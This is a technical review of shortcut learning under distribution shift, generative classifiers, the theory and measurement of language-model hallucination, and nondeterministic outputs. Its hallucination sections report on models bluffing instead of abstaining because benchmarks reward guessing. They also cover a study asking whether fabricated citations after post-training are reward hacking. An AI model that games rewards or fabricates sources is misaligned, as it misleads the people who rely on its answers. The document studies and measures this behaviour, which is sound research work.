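Researchers measure the effect of distribution shift in four main ways. The easiest is to add blur, fog or noise to the test images, as Hekler and colleagues did. Anyone can repeat this test, and it isolates the effect of each change, but real conditions rarely change one at a time. A second way is to collect a new test set by the original procedure, as was done for ImageNet-V2. If accuracy falls, the old test set may have made the classifier look better than it was, or the new images may be harder.

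Testing at an outside hospital is closer to actual use, but the patients, scanners, labels and prevalence all change at once, so the result seldom shows why performance changed. It can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Drains accompany treated pneumothorax everywhere, so a classifier that detects drains rather than pneumothorax could pass the test, as Zech and colleagues pointed out.

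Worst-group accuracy addresses that problem. Researchers divide the test cases into groups by label y and by suspected cue a, and report the accuracy of the group that does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min₍y,a₎ accuracy(y, a)

For pneumothorax, there would be four groups, one for each combination of disease or no disease and drain or no drain. A classifier that detected only the drain would have very low accuracy on patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, even if the test set contained few of them. This method only works if someone suspects the cue and records it for every test case.

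Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, so a good score on shifted data may only reflect a better classifier overall. Researchers therefore plot accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data for many classifiers and fit a line to the points. A classifier above the line has "effective robustness", meaning that it does better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data predicts.

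### Classifying by modelling the whole input

The shortcut problem arises because discriminative training can stop at the first cue that works. A generative classifier has a harder task. It learns what inputs with each label look like, p(x | y), and how common each label is, p(y), and then chooses

ŷ = argmaxᵧ p(x | y) p(y)

By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) equals p(x | y) p(y) / p(x). The denominator is the same for every label, so a generative classifier picks the most probable label without computing p(x).

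To build a generative text classifier, the developer puts a label token in front of each text and trains a language model to predict every token that follows. To classify a comment as toxic or not, the software runs the model once with the "toxic" token in front and once with the "not toxic" token, and chooses the label that makes the comment more probable.

To classify images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Their software adds noise to the image, gives the network a possible label, and measures how well it predicts the noise. It repeats this with 100 samples of noise for each label and chooses the label with the lowest average error. Choosing between two labels takes 200 runs of the network, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. The researchers say this is too much computation to be practical.

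In return, a generative classifier has to learn more than a shortcut. A marker in the corner of an image helps predict the label but hardly helps predict the pixels of the lung, so the network has to keep learning about the lung. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Comments that fitted the shortcut soon stopped contributing to the discriminative model's training, but they kept contributing to the generative model's training about as much as comments that contradicted the shortcut.

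### Sample size and final error

The older theory of generative classifiers concerns how much data they need when training and test data come from the same source. Ng and Jordan compared two simple methods that give each feature a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, adjusts all the weights together to predict the label. Naive Bayes, which is generative, estimates how often each feature occurs under each label and assumes features are independent once the label is known.

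With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. It finds the best possible weights, while naive Bayes is tied to an assumption that is usually false. But naive Bayes can approach its own final error much sooner. It only has to count. To bring all its estimated frequencies for n features within ε of their true values, with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of examples of the order of

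m ≈ (1/ε²) · log(n/δ)

Logistic regression needs on the order of n training examples, where n is the number of features. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies n by a thousand but only doubles log n. Accurate frequencies guarantee accurate labels only under further conditions, such as that a sizeable fraction of the features carry information about the label and are not too strongly correlated.

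On 15 small datasets, naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. The exceptions were mostly datasets too small to show whether logistic regression would have caught up. This theory does not address shortcuts or changed conditions.

### Five benchmarks and a simple example

Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers under distribution shift on five standard benchmarks. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings without looking at shifted data. They compared the generative classifiers with discriminative ones, trained either in the ordinary way or with one of three methods that aim to reduce reliance on shortcuts by giving more weight to hard or rare examples. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others.

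| Benchmark | Task | Ordinary classifier: familiar / shifted | Best remedy: shifted | Generative classifier: familiar / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird, with misleading backgrounds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair, with few blond men in training | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue, from a fourth hospital | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
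| FMoW | Land use in satellite images, from later years | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention various groups | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifiers performed best under shift on all five benchmarks. On Camelyon17, the medical benchmark, the error rate at the new hospital fell from 21.7% to 9.2%. But on CelebA they beat the best remedy by only half a point, and on CivilComments their gain came with a loss of almost 11 points in ordinary accuracy.

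The image comparisons also varied the network along with the training objective, which makes their effects hard to separate. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, while the smallest discriminative classifier had 26 million. Larger versions of that classifier did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but they were still much smaller than the diffusion model and had a different design.

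For text, Li and colleagues did run a matched comparison, using one network design and size for both objectives. The network's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 35.7% when it was trained to predict only the label and 61.4% when it was trained to predict the text with the label in front, so the objective made a large difference. The design mattered too, since the ordinary classifier in their table, which had a different design, reached 53.3% when trained to predict only the label.

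To find out when the advantage should appear, the researchers turned to artificial data. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature:

- a true cue, equal to y plus random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.15, which is reliable enough to classify practically every example by itself
- a shortcut, which has the same sign as y 90% of the time
- 1,024 features of pure noise.

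The generative method was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. Where features vary independently within a class, its weight for a feature is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. For the true cue that is 2 / 0.15², or about 89. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its class averages are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4, and the classifier relies mainly on the true cue. In the experiment, the method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had been trained on thousands.

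The same formula shows when the advantage disappears. If σ rises to 0.6, the weight of the true cue drops to 2 / 0.6², or 5.6, which is only slightly more than the shortcut's 4.4. When Li and colleagues made this change, the generative method did consistently worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The generative method gives the most weight to whatever is most consistent within a class, which helps only if the true cue is more consistent than the shortcut. When there was little noise, logistic regression had less to overfit and did better on both kinds of data. Real diseases can look very different from one patient to the next, while a hospital's metal token always looks the same. Medical images could therefore easily resemble the unfavourable case, although the result on Camelyon17 shows that they don't always.

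### Generative classifiers for text

In a 2025 comparison, Kasa and colleagues at Amazon trained five kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets, varying the network size and the number of training examples over 2,835 runs. The results only partly matched the pattern Ng and Jordan had found. With 12-layer networks, the generative classifiers did better when examples were few, and their lead shrank as examples increased. With one-layer networks, they had no such lead, and only the discriminative classifier kept improving with more data.

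A hybrid model did best with 12 layers and all the data. It learns to fill in masked words, including the label, so it learns about the text but still predicts the label from it in one step.

The group also damaged the test texts until each 12-layer classifier's F1 score dropped by 10%. On average, the discriminative classifier withstood the deletion of 51% of the words, compared with 38% for the generative language model and 54% for a generative classifier based on text diffusion, which learns to restore missing words. Random damage does not test reliance on shortcuts, though, and the researchers say that their findings may not apply under distribution shift. Their results therefore limit the case for generative classifiers without contradicting Li and colleagues.

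### The reply

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) raised a direct challenge by asking whether the advantage under shift comes from the generative objective or from the networks used to test it. Several of them had worked on the 2025 comparison.

They first criticised the artificial example. Linear discriminant analysis assumes bell curves, which suit that data, and solves for its weights directly. Logistic regression adjusts its weights step by step and can go wrong when features outnumber examples. The comparison might therefore reflect the fitting procedure more than the objective. The team replaced the two methods with small neural networks of nearly equal size, 17,410 parameters for the discriminative one and 18,440 for the generative one, and trained both the same way on similar data. The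 discriminative network then did better, both overall and in the worst group, with few examples or many. A second pair of networks, which shared a transformer design, gave the same result.

The team argues that a generative classifier learns the shortcut as part of what each class looks like, so an example without the shortcut looks improbable under its true label. This is compatible with the formula above, in which the outcome depends on how much weight the true cue gets. But some of the generative network's poor performance had a cause other than a preference for shortcuts. Its performance fell to nearly random as the team added noise features, which the team attributes to the need to model the noise as well.

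The team then had a language model rewrite film reviews in Generation Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English. In the training set, 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean style. In the test set, the styles were random. Worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative text model, and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2, an early language model.

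On CivilComments, which Li and colleagues had also used, the worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Classifier | 30 million parameters | 120 million parameters | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before the text (generative) | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

This is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that the teams used different scores to choose their final models. Li's team used an average that gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, while the Amazon team used a score that gives more weight to the common label, "not toxic". The Amazon team's smallest generative model had an accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, the same as a program that always answers "not toxic". That result shows a failure to handle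 a rare label and is weak evidence about shortcuts. Li's generative classifier had an overall accuracy of only 79.8%, lower than that program's, so it probably flagged far more comments as toxic, which by itself improves accuracy on toxic comments. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the threshold each classifier used for calling a comment toxic.

The reply's comparison of BERT and GPT-2 is limited because the models differ in design and earlier training, as the researchers acknowledge. They also ran each text experiment with a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the differences. Still, the results from matched networks refute the general claim that a generative objective protects against shortcuts. For images, the evidence still favours generative classifiers, but none of these studies repeated the image benchmarks with matched networks.

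### Chatbots that answer in prose

A chatbot is generative in a different sense. When asked whether a comment is toxic, it predicts the answer from the comment, p(y | x), which is the discriminative direction. A generative classifier would instead compare how probable the comment is under each label. Li and colleagues note that language models now handle most tasks in the discriminative direction, and suggest trying the generative one.

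Both teams tested putting the label after the text on small models. In Li's matched comparison, this order gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, about the same as training on the label alone, even though the network had also learned to predict every word of the text. In the Amazon experiments, the same order gave the best results at two of the three sizes in the table. So learning to produce text does not reliably protect a model from shortcuts when it then predicts a label, though it does not always hurt.

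None of these experiments measured how often a large chatbot of 2026 relies on shortcuts. The models tested had at most a few hundred million parameters, and most had been trained only on data for one task. A chatbot is trained on a large part of the internet, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to it. If it handles changed conditions better, the reason is more likely to be the variety of its training data than the fact that it writes its answers.

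The argument for generative classifiers is even weaker for the usual vision-language model that reads radiographs. Given an image, the model assigns probabilities to the words of a report, not to the image. Its training therefore doesn't force it to account for every part of the lung, and like a classifier, it can learn to write "pneumothorax" whenever it detects a drain.

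## Why language models state falsehoods, and how hallucination is counted

Shortcuts account for some false reports, but a language model can also state a falsehood when no cue has misled it. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his fellow researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

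Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a widely discussed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. The word also covers speech that a transcription system invents and findings that a model reports without support in the image, but the theory is easiest to follow for simple facts such as birthdays.

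Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The theory explains why a base model produces falsehoods and why post-training fails to remove them.

### Turning a language model into a yes-or-no classifier

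Producing only valid statements should be at least as hard as recognising them. If no classifier can separate true birthdays from false ones, a model that generates birthdays will get some wrong. Kalai and colleagues make this exact with a task they call Is-It-Valid:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members.
2. Toss a coin. For heads, draw a statement from the training text. For tails, draw one from E, giving every error the same chance.
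3. Ask the classifier whether the statement is valid.

The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, so every statement drawn for heads is valid. Real training text contains errors, which should only add to a model's mistakes.

Any language model can be used to classify a text x as valid or an error, because it gives x a probability p̂(x), the product of its token probabilities. The classifier answers "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if a model produced only errors, all equally often.

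This classifier can accept an error. The task presents any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), since tails comes up half the time, but the classifier accepts only statements that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier can also reject a valid statement. Let B be the set of statements to which the model assigns a probability at or below the threshold, 1/|E|, and let p(B) be the share of the training text that falls in B. A valid statement from B appears in the classification task with probability p(B)/2, so doubling this part of the classification error gives p(B). The model produces statements in B with probability p̂(B), which differs from p(B) by δ. B contains at most |V| valid statements, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so valid statements in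 B make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. Errors in B therefore make up at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E| of the output.

Adding the two parts gives the bound:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has far fewer valid answers than wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about half a percentage point. When these counts vary across questions, the ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For a true-or-false question the ratio is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative, so the paper proves a separate theorem for multiple choice.

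The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that falls below the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small because it minimises the same logarithmic penalty used to train image classifiers, applied to the probability of the training text. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 would lower the penalty, so training would push the model in that direction. Post-training optimises for other objectives, so the argument for a small δ applies only to base models.

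### Birthdays that appear once

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then when one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the person's birthday will not be in the remaining text. A new question drawn in the same way as the training statements therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the training text. Alan Turing is the source of this method, which estimates the chance that the next item is new from the share of items that appear exactly once.

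The training text gives no clue to those people's birthdays, and the theory assumes that every date is equally likely, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss on them. They therefore contribute about 10 points of classification error. The bound doubles this, so a base model should state a false birthday at least about 20% of the time.

A model can memorise birthdays that appear once in its training data, so its errors are not about those people. Researchers count them only to estimate how many people are missing from the data altogether.

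"About" hides some corrections. In the full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements that appear once and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the guaranteed minimum is 18% before subtracting δ. With one million it is only 7.7%, because the third term grows to almost 12 points. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get close to the bound. It memorises every birthday it has met and picks a random date for the rest, which gives an error rate of about 20%.

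A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person. It would then abstain much more often than its training text does, which would raise δ to about 20% and lower the bound to zero. The theorem allows this, but pretraining discourages a model from abstaining so often.

Besides lacking facts, some language models make errors because they cannot represent the pattern they need. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of" and had to choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which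 writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D.

### Giving up calibration

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. To prove that a system can avoid them, they describe a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language.

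Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They used an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a model produces statements without a prompt. They found that hallucination depends on a simpler property, "innovation", which is the probability that the model produces a statement outside its training data. In this framework, a model that never produces such statements cannot hallucinate, while one that does will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

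The framework assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that the training data doesn't indicate which unseen statements are true. If one unseen statement in a million is true, a model that generates unseen statements will almost always be wrong when it does so. Collecting more data does not by itself help. Earlier theory needed a further assumption to settle whether a large enough collection could eliminate hallucination, and Das and Srivastava settled the question without that assumption.

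The result depends on the assumption that unseen statements give no hint of their truth. This is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, since the calculator in Kalai's example produces sums that appear in no training text, and the sums are all correct. The result applies to facts that nobody could work out, as does the birthday theorem.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, so something else must explain why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain.

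The team checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) looked at four benchmarks and again found none that rewards abstention. It distinguishes developers who train directly on a benchmark's questions from those who use the scores only to decide which model to release. New scoring rules would affect such release decisions everywhere, but would affect training only where developers train on the benchmark.

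The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. The test names a confidence level t and gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability c of being right expects

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points and should answer. One that is 85% sure expects 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5 points and should not. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, a slip). Some university entrance exams in India already work this way, as the American SAT once did.

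Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the benchmarks that everyone already reports, because a separate hallucination test, however good, would be outnumbered by tests that reward guessing. They later put this argument in the title of their *Nature* article, which Georgia Tech announced in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

### Whether incentives are the cause

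The mathematics shows that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not that the tests caused models to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They attribute falsehoods to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They argue that a transformer continues text by association, has no representation of which facts it lacks, and must always produce something, so rewards can change the style of its falsehoods but not their source. As evidence, they cite their own "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each proposed answer against a structured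 store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer.

That result shows that an outside check works where the store covers the question, but not that only an outside check can work. A transformer must always produce some output, but that output can be "I don't know", and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write this as one more pattern. The dispute is over whether that pattern can track the model's chance of being right. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it can. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) computed the model's confidence from its token probabilities and found that error rates fell steeply as confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97. When the model could abstain, its confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would than the difficulty of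 the question, with an effect about ten times as large as that of other predictors.

The incentive explanation does not easily explain why models fail to adjust when they are told the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made practically no difference.

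On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, all ten models in the main comparison had negative average scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more. A program that abstained every time would have scored zero. The researchers then applied the correct rule themselves, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. GPT-5-mini's score, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. It stayed below zero because the model's stated confidence was too high by an average of 58 points.

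This result is compatible with the GPT-4o result, because confidence can determine which questions a model skips even when a stated penalty doesn't change how many it skips. The experiment also doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who propose changing what developers optimise for, since nobody had trained these models on tests with penalties. It does show that adding a sentence to the instructions was not enough for models of that generation.

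*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most direct test of the incentive explanation. The study preregistered its hypotheses and put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open models, some fresh from pretraining and others at later stages of training. The share of citations that were fabricated rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

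This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model only on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the sources exist, and it scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. But Naboulsi also expected that, if training rewards fabrication, the increase would be greatest where fabricating is most tempting, and it was not. Another possible explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to give citations gives them whether it has any or not. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require changing the reward during training. That verdict seems right for the incentive explanation as a whole, which explains well why developers have had little reason to train models to abstain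 but is less certain as an account of what happens during training.

### Short questions and the choice of denominator

The simplest way to count hallucinations is to ask short questions that each have one indisputable answer. SimpleQA, a set of such questions, has become too easy for models that can search the web. GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% with search, and about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong, which leaves little room for improvement.

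AA-Omniscience, a harder and more recent test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It sorts responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, rewarding correct answers and penalising incorrect ones but not abstentions. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on both accuracy, with 79% of questions right, and net score, with 67.

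Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro highest at 13. The rise from 13 to 67 understates the improvement because the October 2026 version dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

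The ranking by hallucination rate looks quite different. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each. Third, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. The explanation lies in how Artificial Analysis defines the rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it fails to give the right one. The formula leaves out correct answers, so a small model that declines nearly every question can score very well.

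Suppose we give two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and skips 10. Model B gets 30 right, gets 35 wrong, and skips 35.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 35% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 54% |
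| Right answers minus wrong answers | +30 | −5 |

B states more falsehoods than A and gets half as many answers right, but A looks much worse by the first measure, the one Artificial Analysis uses. A's rate is high because it leaves only 40 questions without a correct answer, and it answers 30 of those wrongly.

Something similar probably applies to Claude Fable 5.2. If its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, a score of 67 with 79% right implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. That would be 12 of the 21 questions it did not get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The Gemini 4 models cannot exceed 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, so they do state fewer falsehoods, but they also get fewer questions right than Fable. People may prefer Fable when they can check the answers and Gemini when they cannot. The low Gemini rates are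 also evidence against the claim that transformers cannot withhold an answer, unless software outside the model is doing the withholding.

The rate is still useful because it isolates the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues describe, bluffing instead of abstaining. It does not give the chance that an answer is false, which is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions attempted.

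Mainstream scoring has also started to give credit for avoiding hallucinations. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's headline ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. If the index adds the two percentages without rescaling them, guessing no longer always raises a model's expected score. For a model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and skips the rest, a correct guess would add 0.1 points to its index score and a wrong one would subtract 0.125, so guessing would help only when the model is more than about 56% sure.

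### Long answers, claim by claim

People mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and an explanation can be mostly right but contain a false claim. One way to count errors, used in the theory of Kalai and colleagues, is to count the whole answer as an error if any part of it is false. This gives long answers high error rates even when most of their claims are true. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 40% of answers with ten claims contain at least one falsehood.

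The usual alternative is to split the answer into single claims and check each one. The best-known tool for this, SAFE, uses a language model to extract the claims, write up to five Google queries for each, read the results and decide whether they support the claim. SAFE comes with LongFact, a set of questions on well-documented topics. Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5 models got about 1% of the claims in their LongFact answers wrong.

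Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, got far higher rates from models of the same period. They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many of them about obscure material. A second language model continued each conversation with two follow-up questions, and every question told the model under test to cite its sources. For the first three subjects, the rate is

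hallucinated claims / claims extracted and checked

A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist, has the wrong details, or does not support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example from their own field. A model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this error. The definition is stricter than "plausible falsehood" because a true claim attached to the wrong source also counts as hallucinated.

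| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These were among the best models at the end of 2025, and newer ones should do better. Within each model family, the larger and later versions hallucinated less. The averages combine rates with two different denominators, because for programming the team counted whole responses that contained a non-existent package, import or function.

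Web search eliminated most invented sources. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference dropped from 38.6% to 7.0%. Search reduced misreported content less, especially for GPT-5.2-thinking, where the rate fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

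Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. In the subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn. In programming it fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. More reasoning did not consistently lower the rate. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot, while Opus 4.5's rate hardly changed across its three settings. Longer reasoning tended to produce longer answers, which contained more claims that could be wrong.

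A model can lower its claim-by-claim hallucination rate simply by making fewer claims. Fan and colleagues sampled up to five claims from each response, regardless of length, to keep the comparison fair. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model that makes only safe, general claims still has an advantage.

The team also asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure, to find out when models abstain. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles are absent from the training data, while obscure ones appear just enough to make a guess worthwhile. The birthday theorem treats a fact as either present or absent, but many hallucinations may come from cases in between, where the training data include the name but not the details.

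### Errors by automated judges

Checking claims by hand is slow, so language models do nearly all of it, and they make mistakes too. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check the roughly 120 claims in ten HalluHard responses. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supports a claim. The HalluHard judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, and SAFE did so 81.8% of the time. SAFE reads only the snippets that Google returns, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is deep in a document. The HalluHard judge opens the full text, including PDF files. All these percentages come from a small sample that covers only research questions.

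An error rate of 12% in the judge matters most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose the judge misclassifies 12% of sound claims and 12% of hallucinated ones. If 30% of claims are hallucinated, it will report 0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12, or about 35%. If only 5% are, it will report about 16%, more than three times the true figure, because most of the claims it flags are sound. Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound claims it flags, can correct for this:

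true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The correction works only if those two figures stay constant, and they may not for a judge that searches the web. During Naboulsi's study, the judge's search results got worse, and it began to classify real publications as fabricated because it could not find them. Naboulsi therefore treats the rates from that period as upper limits, and had part of the material judged again to measure the effect.

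A judge can also be stricter with one model than with another. Fan and colleagues excluded Gemini with web search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. If they had included it, the judge would have counted sound claims as hallucinations for Gemini but not for its competitors.

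## Why the same question can get different answers

Most of the tests described so far record one answer to each question, but a language model may give a different answer the next time. The four main causes are random sampling, rounding differences on the server, a change in the wording of the question, and a change of model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, add that answers from a system connected to live databases or web pages can also vary because the information it receives changes.

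### Sampling

At temperatures above zero, the software draws each token at random. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, two draws agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Fixing the seed makes the answer repeatable if the model, the whole input and the arithmetic stay the same.

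A small difference in wording matters more in an agent, a system in which a language model takes actions through other software. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer writes to a company's support agent. The agent might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third.

### Rounding differences at temperature zero

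Most servers can return different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Test suites and automated judges rely on the output being identical, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

The same question can get different answers because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. *Notes & Learnings* (2025) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 to whole numbers. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253, and adding 23.4 again gives 1,276. Adding the two 23.4s first gives 46.8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,277.

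A language model computes its scores from enormous numbers of such additions, and other people's requests can change their order:

1. To save time, the server processes requests that arrive together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The software chooses how to divide long sums among the processor's cores, and its choice depends on the size of the batch.
3. A different division adds the numbers in a different order, so the scores of the tokens change slightly.
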